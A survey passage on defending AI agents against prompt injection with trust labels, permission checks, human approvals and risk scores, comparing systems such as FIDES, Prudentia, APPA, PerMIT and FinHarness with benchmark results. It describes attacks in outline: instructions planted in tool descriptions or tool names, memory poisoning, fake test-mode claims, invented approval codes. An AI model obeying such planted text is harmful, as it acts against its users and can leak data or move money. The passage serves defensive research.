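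The table is lenient about code edits. An edit also sends data, because everyone with access to the repository can read it. If Ana has access, the second condition would forbid code edits from read 2 onwards, just as it forbids email to her. A developer who applies the condition only to email leaves edits as a way around it.

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the name of an action reveals very little about its effect, since a click may open a menu or authorise a payment. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) adapts the FIDES checks to such agents. It treats all clicking and typing as consequential and allows them only in trusted regions of the screen, while scrolling is allowed everywhere.

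### What a middle level adds

In the table, reading Dev's test log removes the agent's access to the build settings but still lets it edit code. A system with only two trust levels can't do this because it must treat Dev either as a member of staff or as a stranger. Trust can also fall only once in such a system, so showing the agent which permissions it would lose by reading something adds little. A middle level lets the agent choose between reads that would remove different permissions.

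A middle level can also give a doubtful tool a treatment of its own. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, work with WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to a visiting agent, such as one for checking out a shopping basket. Their browser sorts these tools into three tiers:

| Tier | Which tools | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Verified origin, and the tool behaves as declared | The agent may use it directly |
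| Yellow | Verified origin, but the tool declares that it changes something around it | A light check of its content comes first |
| Red | No legitimate origin, or the browser has seen it misbehave | Quarantine or a block; the user may get a request for consent |

With only green and red tiers, a legitimate checkout tool would either run unchecked or interrupt the user. The yellow tier adds an automatic check instead, and the design asks for consent only in the red tier so that users don't tire of the requests. Lee and colleagues did not test the consent screen, so this benefit is unconfirmed.

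A tool can also lose its tier. If a tool declared as read-only starts sending data elsewhere, the browser moves it to red and adds the new label to the tool's output, where the agent can read it. The tool may already have sent the first batch of data by then.

In the experiments, labels alone did not stop injections in tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 69 of 80 runs without any defence and in 71 of 80 with labels. But the labels were wrong, because an advertising script on a page shares the page's origin and its malicious tools were therefore labelled as verified. The experiment thus provides little evidence of how agents would respond to correct labels. When a second model without tools read the descriptions first, no attack got through, but an attacker who knew that model's instructions got 15 of 16 injections past it by moving the malicious instruction into the tool's name.

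More levels also mean more decisions for users. Early versions of LOMAC supported a third level for users' own files and the internal network. People then needed separate text editors for files at different levels and had to pick the right one each time, so Fraser left the feature out of the later prototype. A manual page for a later BSD version, DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, describes grades from 0 to 65,535. A scale that long is useful only if different grades carry different permissions. If every tool required either the lowest or the highest grade, the system would effectively have two levels.

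### Text that outlives its tool or its session

WebMCP-Phalanx assigns tiers to tools, whereas the low-water-mark rule assigns a level to whatever reads the data. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why this difference matters. A tool on one page returned text that told the agent to make a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page, and the browser removed the first page's tools. Because the text was still in the conversation, the attack succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 80% when the browser removed nothing. The rate fell to zero when the full system also withdrew the labels on the removed tool's text.

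Long-term memory extends this problem beyond a single conversation, since an agent that saves untrusted text without its label can treat that text as fully trusted in a later run. In an attack called Trojan Hippo, a single untrusted tool result plants an instruction that stays inactive in memory until a later session.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to resist such attacks. Anything that came from outside stays untrusted for as long as it is in memory. As in FIDES, the planning model sees only a reference to it, and a second model without tools searches the stored text. Before an outside value can reach a sensitive tool, it has to pass a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Once approved, the value becomes trusted. Jiang and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that every argument reaching a sensitive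 tool is either something the user typed or a value that passed this gate for that tool.

The proof assumes that the gate's decisions are right. In the basic design the user makes them, but a language model can do so instead. No attack succeeded in tests on Trojan Hippo with models at the gate, but the theorem guarantees only that an attack has to go through the gate. A careless user or a model that misclassifies the attack could still let it through.

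An acceptance covers one exact value and one tool, but it is not limited to a particular task or date. If Ben accepts a customer's address so that the agent can email a question about a crash, the agent may write to that address in an unrelated run months later without asking again.

PerMIT can also share memories between users. Once enough users have accepted an item for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and other users' agents can trust it without a new check or any decision by their own user. In a trial with up to 90 agents building a shared store, none of the injections that Jiang and colleagues tried to plant directly reached this status.

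### Stranded tasks

Some tasks can't start under strict rules because the information they need exists only in untrusted text. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text. The agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post, so the name carries the post's label. The agent then can't use the name in a consequential action without some form of endorsement.

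Such tasks are common enough to matter. On one benchmark, an earlier design whose planner never sees the screen completed 18.5% of tasks. Seip and colleagues' system completed 86.2% with the same model. It shows the planner the trusted parts of the screen and can endorse values by checking them against independent trusted sources. Because the two systems differ in more than one way, endorsement doesn't explain the whole gap.

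Self-revocation also leaves some tasks half done. Suppose the export fix needs changes to three files. The agent edits two of them at level 1, then opens the public bug report to check which file name caused the crash. This drops its trust level to 0, so the checker denies the third edit. The repository now contains a partial fix, which may be worse than none. The agent can't undo the first two edits either, because that would also require editing the files.

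An agent handles this somewhat better than the programs Sze and colleagues studied. If the checker returns the refusal as text instead of aborting the run, the agent can at least tell Ben which file is still missing.

Their remedy of refusing the read instead of the later write is harder to apply to agents. An operating system tracks which files a program has open. An agent's unfinished work is mostly a plan, which may not be written anywhere in the conversation, so when the agent asks to open the bug report, the policy checker can't detect that a third edit is still to come. The checker can calculate which privileges the read will remove, but only the model could determine whether it still needs them.

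## Showing the agent the loss before it acts

The export fix failed halfway because the model never received the checker's calculation of what the agent would lose by a read. Two recent systems give the model this information. Prudentia, the agent by Kolluri and colleagues, has the rules in its instructions and can plan around them from the start. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that holds back any call that would lower the agent's label until the agent accepts the loss or finds another way.

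The agent needs this information because the permissions a task requires depend on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can prepare a report on its own machine or send the records to an outside analysis service. The second plan can't work without sending the records out, so even minimal permissions for that plan won't keep them in the company. To keep them there, the agent has to pick the first plan. If G is the set of permissions the agent holds and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. If the agent reads untrusted text, G also shrinks during the task.

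### What Prudentia's planner knows

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES, so it also hides untrusted text in variables. They include each tool's policy in its description, so the model has advance information about which tools need a trusted context. If the model calls one of these tools from an untrusted context, the user must approve the call. The model also has the rules for labeling its own context, which starts out trusted and becomes permanently untrusted if the model opens a variable without endorsement. The enforcement code tracks the label separately and doesn't rely on the model to apply these rules correctly.

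Before opening a variable, the model must call a planning tool and write down why it needs to see the text, why it can't pass the variable along or question the second model instead, what it expects to find, and which of its remaining calls need a trusted context. The tool only acknowledges the plan, and the enforcement code doesn't use it. This step is meant to make the model state what it would lose by opening the variable while it can still choose not to.

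The instructions also include advice to finish every call that needs a trusted context before giving that context up, and to open variables as late as possible. Kolluri and colleagues express the cost in interruptions to the user. Each approval or endorsement counts as one, and the model's objective is to complete the task securely with as few interruptions as possible.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

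The model can open a variable in two ways. It can ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted. Or it can accept the taint and open the variable without asking, after which every consequential action needs approval. (Prudentia then opens all the other variables too, since keeping them hidden no longer preserves any permissions.)

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the choice with a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which takes one consequential action. With an endorsement, the user answers one question instead of approving ten calls. In general, endorsement interrupts the user once, while accepting the taint interrupts them once for each of the n consequential actions that follow. The model's instructions are therefore to ask for endorsement when n is 2 or more and to accept the taint otherwise.

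When n = 0, accepting the taint doesn't interrupt the user. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of a day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The model noted in its plan that no consequential action would follow, opened the appointments and the email, and answered without asking the user for anything. When n = 1, both options interrupt the user equally often, but approval seems better because the user judges one finished call instead of vouching for everything in a text.

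For the same reason, using one endorsement for the ten-item list is riskier than approving each item separately. Suppose the email contained an eleventh, malicious item that the user overlooked. The context would still be trusted after the endorsement, so the checker would let the agent carry out that item. With separate approvals, the user would be asked about that item too.

The user might not read that question, though. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) report in *FLOWSH*, citing Anthropic, that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. One question that people read might be safer than eleven that they approve without reading. Kolluri and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it is, because they assumed that a person would stop any harmful call.

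Seip and colleagues remove the person from endorsement. In their system, a component that hasn't seen the untrusted value uses trusted sources to work out what that value should be, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their choosing accepted. This works for the name of a software package but wouldn't work for the to-do list, since no trusted source could predict what is on it.

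Prudentia has no similar shortcut for private data. The agent can't ask the user to declassify a document permanently, because Kolluri and colleagues think the decision to share depends too much on the situation. Instead, the user decides on each call that would share private data.

### Measuring how often the agent needs a person

Let v be the number of interventions in a run, counting both approvals and endorsements. Kolluri and colleagues define two measures:

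- The approval load (they call it "HITL load", for "human in the loop") is the sum of v over all runs that completed their task.
- TCR@k, for "task completion rate", is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with v ≤ k. TCR@0 allows no help from a person, and TCR@∞ allows any amount.

Suppose an agent completes two of four tasks alone and one with three approvals, then fails the last after six approvals. Its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. Its approval load is 3 because the six approvals in the failed run don't count. In most failed runs, the agent kept repeating a forbidden action, and Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would soon have stopped it. Because failed runs are excluded, a low approval load can also mean that the agent completed few tasks, so it is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

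The evaluation compared Prudentia with FIDES and two simpler agents on AgentDojo, without attacks and assuming that the user approves every request. The first simpler agent needs approval for every consequential action. The second adds label checks and needs approval only when a check fails. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without human intervention (TCR@0), with the approval load in brackets. All figures are averages over five repetitions.

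| Model | Plain agent | Plain agent with label checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 (59.4) | 38.4 (39.4) | 50.3 (7.8) | 42.5 (23.8) |
| o3-mini | 24.3 (48.2) | 35.5 (32.4) | 50.1 (18.8) | 59.1 (16.4) |
| o4-mini | 32.8 (48.6) | 42.5 (34.6) | 53.2 (36.8) | 59.4 (19.2) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 (52.0) | 43.4 (40.4) | 57.1 (41.3) | 72.7 (7.3) |

With o3-mini, Prudentia completed nine percentage points more tasks without human help than FIDES did, at a similar approval load. With o4-mini, the approval load fell from 36.8 to 19.2. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when help was unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%), a difference within the variation between repetitions. GPT-5 gained the most and needed human help for fewer than one in ten of the tasks it completed.

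GPT-4o, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on both measures, although it completed more tasks when help was unlimited (61.4% against 56.3%). Perhaps a model has to be fairly good at planning before information about costs helps it much. Four models from one company can't establish that, but if it's true, graded signals should be more useful to current models, which plan far better than GPT-4o.

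The gains also differed by type of task. When the agent could finish a task without reading any untrusted text itself, Prudentia helped mainly by opening fewer variables unnecessarily. When the agent had to read such text, the choice between endorsement and approval reduced the load by a factor of up to 2.5.

This planning costs money. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 1.5 to 3.3 US cents under FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents under Prudentia, which has much longer instructions and takes more turns. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost, but they suggest training the instructions into the model.

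### WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where attackers have planted instructions in issues and posts. The user only asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. Across four models, attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 29% of the 48 GitLab cases and in 36% to 61% of the 36 Reddit cases. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent in every comparison.

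WASP is poor evidence that showing an agent the loss of trust helps, though. An agent can comment or upvote without reading what strangers wrote, so it never has to decide whether reading it is worth the loss. FIDES, whose planner doesn't know the policies, achieved similar results.

Members of the same team have since worked on adding labels to products. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental label tracking in GitHub's command-line coding agent, and lists making the agent aware of labels and policies as future work. For now, the explanations go to the user. In a sample policy for the chat service Teams, the approval request lists the channel members who aren't yet allowed to read the message's contents. A developer could give the agent the same list before it writes the message.

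### Computing the label before the call

Prudentia's planner has to predict its losses from general rules, whereas APPA's checker computes the loss for each call. APPA's labels work and combine like those in the bug-report example. The developer declares the label each tool's result will have. If the context has label L and the declared label is d, the checker combines L with d before the call runs. It then applies the tool's conditions to that future label instead of the current one.

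Suppose Ben's agent has just read Dev's test log, so its label is (Ben, Chloe; 1). Code edits still require level 1, and changes to the build settings require level 2.

| Proposed call | Declared label of the result | Label after the call | What APPA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the release checklist | Ana, Ben, Chloe; 2 | Ben, Chloe; 1 | Runs the call |
| Open the public bug report | everyone; 0 | Ben, Chloe; 0 | Waits for the agent to accept the loss |
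| Edit the export code | everyone; 2 | Ben, Chloe; 1 | Runs the call |
| Change the build settings | everyone; 2 | Ben, Chloe; 1 | Refuses |

The agent gets a warning only when it has something to lose.

Using the future label also catches leaks that happen within a single call. In tests by Kravchenko and colleagues, one tool reads a confidential finance file and emails it in the same call. A checker that uses only the current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the file yet and the label falls only after the email has gone. APPA takes the file's label into account before the call runs, and blocks it because the outside recipient isn't a permitted reader.

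This calculation can be wrong if the developer's declarations are wrong, so APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it. A tool without a declaration gets an "unknown" label, which blocks nothing until a later action depends on it. If the software can't establish the label at that point, the action fails. This default is safer than the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which treats an unlabelled tool as trusted.

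### Accepting the loss

When a call meets its conditions but would lower the label, it runs only after the agent explicitly accepts the lower label. APPA can leave this decision to the model, even though its design assumes that an attacker might control the model, because accepting can only remove permissions. At worst, an agent following an attacker's instructions could use this step to leave itself unable to finish its task.

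Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs information from a customer's support ticket. Reading the ticket would restrict the agent's audience to company staff, so it could no longer file a public GitHub issue. An agent with no public issue to file can accept this restriction, but one that still has to file an issue should get what it needs from the ticket without reading the original.

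### Ways forward after a failed check

If a call fails because the agent's trust level is too low or a recipient isn't allowed to read the data, reading more won't help, since reading can only lower a label. APPA therefore lists other steps that the developer's policy makes available when it refuses a call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a search finds a way to clear the refusal whenever the registered steps allow one. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the model, such as an administrator widening access to a file.

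| Way forward | When it helps | What happens to the agent's label |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | The call is allowed but would lower the label | It falls for the rest of the run |
| Complete a prerequisite | A rule requires another action first | It stays the same unless that action's own result lowers it |
| Get a ruling for one call | The label is too low for this call | It stays the same, and the next such call needs a new ruling |
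| Use a trusted transformation | A cleaned copy of the data would do | Only the label of the cleaned copy counts |
| Start a child run | The agent needs something from text it shouldn't read itself | It stays the same until the child returns something |

A prerequisite rule might require the agent to log a legal clearance before it emails contract terms to a client. Once the agent has logged the clearance, it can send the email. Other rules forbid repeating an action, such as sending a release code a second time. The agent can't undo the first send, so only someone with the power to waive the rule can allow another.

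A ruling comes from an authority that the developer has registered. An authority can be a set of fixed rules, a person or a second model, and the developer limits in advance what each one may approve. Each ruling covers one exact call, including its recipient and text, much like an approval in Prudentia. So an agent that had accepted the taint of the ten-item list would again need ten rulings.

A transformation changes the data instead. In one test task, the agent has to look in a confidential personnel file to find out who is helping a new employee settle in, then email that name to the onboarding team. Trusted code removes the personal details from the file, and the agent works from the cleaned copy. This resembles endorsement, except that the developer vouches for the code beforehand and nobody has to inspect the text during the run.

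### Child runs with a fixed return format

A child run is a temporary copy of the agent that reads the risky text in the original's place. It starts with the conversation and current label of the original agent, its parent. If children started out fully trusted, an agent could clear the label on private data by handing the data to a child. Whatever the child reads lowers only the child's label.

If the parent discards the child, the parent's label doesn't change. If the child returns an ordinary value with a lower label, the parent has to accept that loss like any other. To avoid this loss, the parent can fix a return format before the child reads anything. The format can include yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits and choices from a closed list, but no free text.

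This could let the agent complete the export fix. After two edits at level 1, the agent needs to know which of several candidate files causes the reported crash. It starts a child that can return only one of those file names. The child reads the bug report, drops to level 0, returns a name and ends. The parent then makes the last edit at level 1, provided the developer has decided to trust answers in this format.

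As with restricted answers in FIDES, a malicious report could still make the child return the wrong file name, so Kravchenko and colleagues let the developer decide whether to trust the format. Seip and colleagues object to relying on formats at all, because a false value can look exactly like a genuine one. A wrong name from a list of source files does limited damage, but a wrong payment recipient could be very costly. Discarding a child also doesn't undo what it did in the outside world, such as sending an email.

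### Commands with unpredictable costs

To warn an agent in advance, the software has to know what a tool call will read. That is easy when the agent opens an email but hard when it runs a shell command, because one short line can start a script that opens hundreds of files and contacts several servers. Kim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Prudentia, argue that nobody can reliably predict the effects of such commands.

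Their shell, Flowsh, runs the command in a sandbox and adjusts the label whenever the command opens a file or a network connection. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer and applies them to the real files only if the final label allows it or the user approves. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requires approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 5.8 times fewer on a set of office tasks. Its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

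With such a shell, the cost is known only after the command has run, but the agent may still have a choice about reading the output. Flowsh returns the output with its label. An agent built like FIDES could keep the output in a variable and show the planner only the label, letting the planner decide whether the output is worth reading.

### APPA in 6,600 test runs

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks in which attackers try to poison the agent's memory, take over its decisions or extract data. Bench-Corp, which they designed alongside APPA, has 20 multi-step office tasks, such as forwarding a whistleblower's allegations without revealing who made them. In each of five setups, each model ran every task five times under ordinary instructions and five times under "chaos" instructions that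 encourage it to follow commands it finds in data, for a total of 3,600 runs on AgentThreatBench and 3,000 on Bench-Corp.

They had two reasons for not using AgentDojo. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of the benchmark's injections in 160 undefended runs, so any defence would have looked perfect. The tasks also tend to end soon after the agent reads untrusted text, so preserving the agent's trust brings no benefit.

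The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the three models and both kinds of instructions. FIDES has separate rows for a version that only checks calls and one that also hides untrusted text.

| Benchmark | Setup | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp | APPA without enforcement | 88–93 | 30–38 |
| Bench-Corp | APPA | 87–91 | 0 |
| Bench-Corp | FIDES, checks only | 36–45 | 26–35 |
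| Bench-Corp | FIDES with hiding | 36–46 | 27–35 |
| AgentThreatBench | No defence | 83–98 | 12–67 |
| AgentThreatBench | APPA | 64–77 | 0 |
| AgentThreatBench | FIDES, checks only | 56–74 | 0–31 |
| AgentThreatBench | FIDES with hiding | 24–74 | 0–25 |

On Bench-Corp, APPA stopped every attack with almost no loss in completed tasks. On AgentThreatBench, it completed 14 to 28 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent with the same model and instructions. The restricted return formats caused part of this gap. In three of the memory tasks, the agent nearly always gave a correct answer in the permitted format but missed the exact phrase the scoring code checked for.

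No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 runs with enforcement. These runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so they cover far fewer than 1,320 kinds of attack.

The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence. Kravchenko and colleagues configured both FIDES versions themselves, and they acknowledge that their policies leave out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending something only once or only after a required earlier step. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' own tests, so its high attack rates here probably come from the missing rules. The Kravchenko paper also has ties to the company Archestra, which lists three of the five authors as its chief executive, chief technology officer and founding engineer. The corresponding author uses an Archestra email address.

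### Did showing the cost make the difference?

Both systems give the agent both new information and new options, so their overall results don't show the effect of each. Kravchenko and colleagues removed parts of APPA in 400 further runs of Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna. Without child runs, the agent completed 56.5% of tasks instead of 88.0%. Without remedy plans, which let it carry out one of the listed ways forward, it completed 35.0%. No attack succeeded in either version, so these options increased task completion but did not measurably improve safety.

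These experiments removed options, and the second also removed information. The agent without remedy plans lost the tool for carrying them out, the instructions for using it and the details of what was on offer, and got a final refusal instead. It may also have lost the ability to accept a lower label, since APPA treats acceptance as one of the ways forward. A large drop was therefore likely whether or not the agent had been using cost information well. The full version also ran earlier than the two reduced ones, which makes the comparison slightly less exact.

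Kolluri and colleagues did not remove Prudentia's parts one by one, but their measures rule out one explanation for its gains. An endorsement counts as an intervention, so a task that counts towards TCR@0 can't have involved one. The gains of nine points with o3-mini and nearly 16 with GPT-5 therefore can't come from using endorsement, which leaves the policies in the tool descriptions, the planning tool and the new instructions. The instructions are a serious rival to the explanation that showing the loss helped, because a model could follow the advice to open variables late without knowing what it would lose by opening one.

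A cleaner test would keep all the options and change only the text. Some APPA agents would see how a read will lower their label, while others would see only a request to confirm. For Prudentia, the control agent would have endorsement, the planning tool and the same advice, but no policies in the tool descriptions. Neither paper makes such a comparison. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which proposes making agents pay for temporary permissions, leaves open the empirical question of whether visible costs reduce excess privileges without getting in the way of legitimate work.

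## Risk scores and budgets

A label can show an agent that opening a bug report will remove its access to the editing tool, but not that one payment is ten times as risky as another, or that several slightly odd requests add up to something serious. Numbers can show both, and a developer can limit their total. But someone has to choose the numbers, and most systems that use them rely on educated guesses.

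### Risk tokens and lines of credit

The idea comes from the handling of secret documents. In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported on what kept agencies from sharing information. According to The Washington Times (2004), the existing system dated from the 1940s and classified each document by the damage its disclosure could do. JASON wanted to judge each transaction by the chance that it would go wrong. For example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

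JASON proposed measuring this risk in tokens. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) quotes JASON's example, in which one token stands for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Tokens for other kinds of access would have values in a common unit, so people could trade them. JASON gave no method for calculating those values.

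Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, supplied one. For a person reading a document, they define

risk = value of the information × probability that the person discloses it

The system always allows access below a soft boundary on the scale and always refuses it above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing, and charges the risk above the soft boundary to the person's line of risk credit.

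The probability depends mainly on the person's clearance level s and the document's level o. With the parameters of their worked example, the formulas are

temptation T = 10^(o − s) / (11 − o)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − T))

Each level is worth ten times as much as the one below. For a person with clearance level 5, leaving aside accidental slips (which have their own formula), this gives:

| Document level | Value | Probability of disclosure | Risk |
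|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.8% | about 480 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5.6% | about 5,600 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 26.9% | about 269,000 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | about 10,000,000 |

If the soft boundary is 10,000 and the hard boundary is 1,000,000, the person can read documents at levels 4 and 5 without using any of their risk budget. Reading a level 6 document uses about 259,000 of the budget, and they can't read level 7 documents. The traditional rule would refuse both levels 6 and 7.

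Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are guesses, and argue that every access rule is a guess about what people will do. The curve never falls below 4.7%, which implies that even the most trusted person would leak the least sensitive memo about one time in twenty.

In their prototype, a user submitted an enquiry along with the most risk they would accept. The planning software first listed several ways to answer, each with its risk and expected quality, then deducted the risk of the one the user chose. An AI agent could receive the same kind of options before a tool call.

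But only people could buy exceptions. Programs in the same system stayed under strict label rules. Cheng and colleagues expected staff to spend carefully because the organisation would reward good results per unit of risk, possibly with money. An AI agent has no salary at stake, so a line of credit changes its choices only if the model responds to a stated cost.

Later work addressed some of these gaps. In *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, Clark, Tapiador and colleagues (2010) dealt with documents whose sensitivity level is uncertain or changes over time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect. This objection applies strongly to AI agents, because an agent that follows a planted instruction could use up its whole risk allowance in seconds.

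### How FinHarness scores a conversation

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, describe a wrapper for agents that handle loans, payments and customer records. One of its scores tracks how suspicious the user's requests have been. At each user turn k, fixed rules look for warning signs and give each a number:

| Sign | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action requested | 0 to 0.80 | Weight 0.4 |
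| Amount above about 100,000 yuan | 0.40 | Weight 0.3 |
| High-risk financial product | 0.40 | Weight 0.3 |
| Pressure or urgency | 0.85 | Counts in full |
| Typical injection wording | 0.85 | Counts in full |
| Reference to something that never came up | 0.85 | Counts in full and never fades |
| Claim that the system is in test mode | 0.85 | Counts in full and never fades |
| Invented approval code | 0.70 | Counts in full and never fades |

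FinHarness adds up the weighted signs and compares the sum with each sign that counts in full. The highest of these numbers is the turn's score, s_k. (Two weaker signs, such as a sudden jump to a more serious kind of action, can contribute at most 0.30.) The session score then combines the new turn with the past:

C_k = max(s_k, g × C_(k−1))

The score starts at 0. The factor g is normally 0.7, so an old concern loses 30% of its weight with each quiet turn. Once any of the last three signs in the table appears, g is 1 for the rest of the session, so the score can no longer fall.

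FinHarness turns the session score into advice. The advice is "unsafe" at 0.5 or more, "uncertain" from 0.25 up to 0.5, and "safe" at 0.1 or less. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the agent gets no advice. FinHarness adds the advice to the agent's instructions with a list of the signs that appeared and their numbers, so the agent can weigh the evidence.

Here are three sessions in which something happens in the first turn and the next four turns are harmless. The payment request scores 0.34 because it combines a fairly serious action (0.55 × 0.4) with a large amount (0.40 × 0.3).

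| Turn | Large payment request | Injection wording | Invented approval code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, uncertain | 0.85, unsafe | 0.70, unsafe |
| 2 | 0.24, no advice | 0.60, unsafe | 0.70, unsafe |
| 3 | 0.17, no advice | 0.42, uncertain | 0.70, unsafe |
| 4 | 0.12, no advice | 0.29, uncertain | 0.70, unsafe |
| 5 | 0.08, safe | 0.20, no advice | 0.70, unsafe |

The payment request stops counting after one quiet turn, which seems right, and the invented code counts until the session ends. It is harder to justify how quickly the injection wording fades, because it starts with the highest score of the three, yet the advice disappears after four harmless messages. This score also covers only what the user types, so a paragraph planted in a bug report wouldn't raise it.

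None of these cut-offs blocks anything. Before each tool call, FinHarness computes another score from the tool's permissions, its arguments, earlier results and the order of calls, and takes the higher of this score and C. A second language model, the judge, then examines the call. If the judge finds it unsafe, FinHarness blocks it. If the judge is uncertain, FinHarness gives the agent the evidence without blocking the call. The agent can then refuse, change its plan, ask a person or carry on.

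The scores also determine which judge examines the call. A cheap model examines it unless the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, in which case a stronger model does. In one example, a customer wants approval for a 20-million-yuan invoice that describes fake trade. Each step scores 0.22, so the fifth brings the sum to 1.10. After receiving the evidence, the agent passes the case to a person.

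### What the evidence achieved

Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. With FinHarness, attack success fell from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%, a difference of two requests. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that approved fewer than half of the legitimate requests without FinHarness. A current model would have very different attack success and approval rates before FinHarness was added.

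Much of the improvement may come from the judge. Using the stronger judge on every call, without any of these scores, gave 17.8% attack success and 36.4% approvals. Jia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in attack success between that setup and FinHarness. The scores did save money, since FinHarness consulted the stronger judge 138 times, while a version that always used it did so 646 times and reduced attack success to 8.4%.

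To find out what the agent did with the evidence, Jia and colleagues ran 856 more attacks and compared FinHarness with a cheap judge that checked every call.

| Outcome of the attack (%) | Cheap judge | FinHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked it | 42.8 | 30.1 |
| Agent refused | 6.4 | 22.1 |
| Agent passed it to a person | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Failed in another way | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Succeeded | 24.1 | 20.1 |

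Refusals by the agent rose by 15.7 percentage points, but the share of attacks that failed rose by only 4.0, so most of the extra refusals seem to have replaced blocks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because FinHarness also had the stronger judge and a memory of earlier steps. The set also contained no legitimate requests, so the comparison can't show how often the evidence makes an agent refuse an honest customer.

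Another comparison by Jia and colleagues separates the effect of advice from that of blocking more clearly. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail, flagged many suspicious steps for human review. When the agent got these alerts as advice, 40.2% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with no defence. Jia and colleagues calculated from the same logs that if every alert had stopped the run, only 5.6% of attacks would have succeeded, but approvals of legitimate requests would have dropped from 50.5% to 26.2%. These results may not hold for other models.

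More evidence sometimes made the defense less effective. Among 24 attacks that directly asked for a forbidden action, six succeeded against FinHarness and two against the cheap judge. In one of the six, the accumulated score triggered the stronger judge, which received the warning signs but accepted the attacker's claim to be correcting a data-entry error. Nobody tested attackers who knew the rules, and such attackers could also plant text that imitates FinHarness's evidence.

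### The irreversibility budget

FinHarness scores one conversation at a time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) addresses losses that many agents cause together. Its example is a company with fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure per trading day. A supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy immediately. Each order passes its own check, but together they put the company far over its limit.

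They propose a shared account that software outside the agents maintains. Before an order goes out, the software estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or cancellation. It charges the 95th percentile of that loss, which the real loss should exceed only one time in twenty. In their simulation this is 0.52 times the order's value, so a $20,000 order uses up $10,400 of the budget. The software checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the order if the charge would exceed any of them.

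In 300 simulated runs with fifty agents, checking orders one by one always let the agents exceed the company's limit, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents the factor was 48. The shared budget kept every run within the limit at both sizes.

The factor of 48 arises because the fleet grew twentyfold while the limit stayed at $250,000, which multiplied the earlier factor of 2.4 by 20. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might well tolerate more exposure. But whatever the exact factor, a check on single orders can't enforce a limit on their sum.

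Splitting orders doesn't get around the budget, because the charge depends on value. An attacker who broke a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the separate checks but only $459,000 past the shared budget. Waiting for losses to appear works less well. A circuit breaker that stopped all agents once observed losses reached the limit still let losses grow to 2.2 times the limit when its information arrived late.

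The budget's drawback is lost business. It let through only 14% of the orders during the rush, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait until it refilled. The simulated agents placed orders at random and ignored the balance, so the simulation tested only blocking. Real agents that knew the balance might save some of it for more urgent orders, but the simulation can't show whether they would.

### A risk weight on each route

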